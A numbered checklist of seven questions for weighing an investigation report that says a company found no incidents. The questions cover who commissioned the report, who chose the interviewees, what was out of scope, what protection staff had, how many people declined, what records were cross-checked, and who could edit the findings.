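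1. Who asked? An outsider with no say over careers is better than a manager or a company lawyer.
2. Who chose the interviewees? A list that the investigators drew up themselves is better than one the company supplied.
3. What was out of scope? This covers dates, topics and the definition of "incident", which may exclude near misses. It is worth checking the evidence as well as the terms: Wijk and colleagues saw almost no transcripts from the first 11 days of their agreed period.
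4. What protection did staff have? The report should say who can see the notes and what the company promised in writing.
5. How many people declined? Twenty interviews are much more reassuring if the investigators approached 22 people than if they approached 60. People who knew something may have been the likeliest to refuse.
6. What did the investigators check? They should say which records they compared with the interviews, how they knew the records were complete, and whether staff mentioned incidents that were already in the logs. If staff left out most of the known incidents, their silence about unknown ones is worth very little.
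7. Who could edit the report, and were the investigators free to say whether the company had removed anything important? "Found no incidents" may also be the company's summary of a longer report that it hasn't published, in which case the reader should ask to see the investigators' own words.
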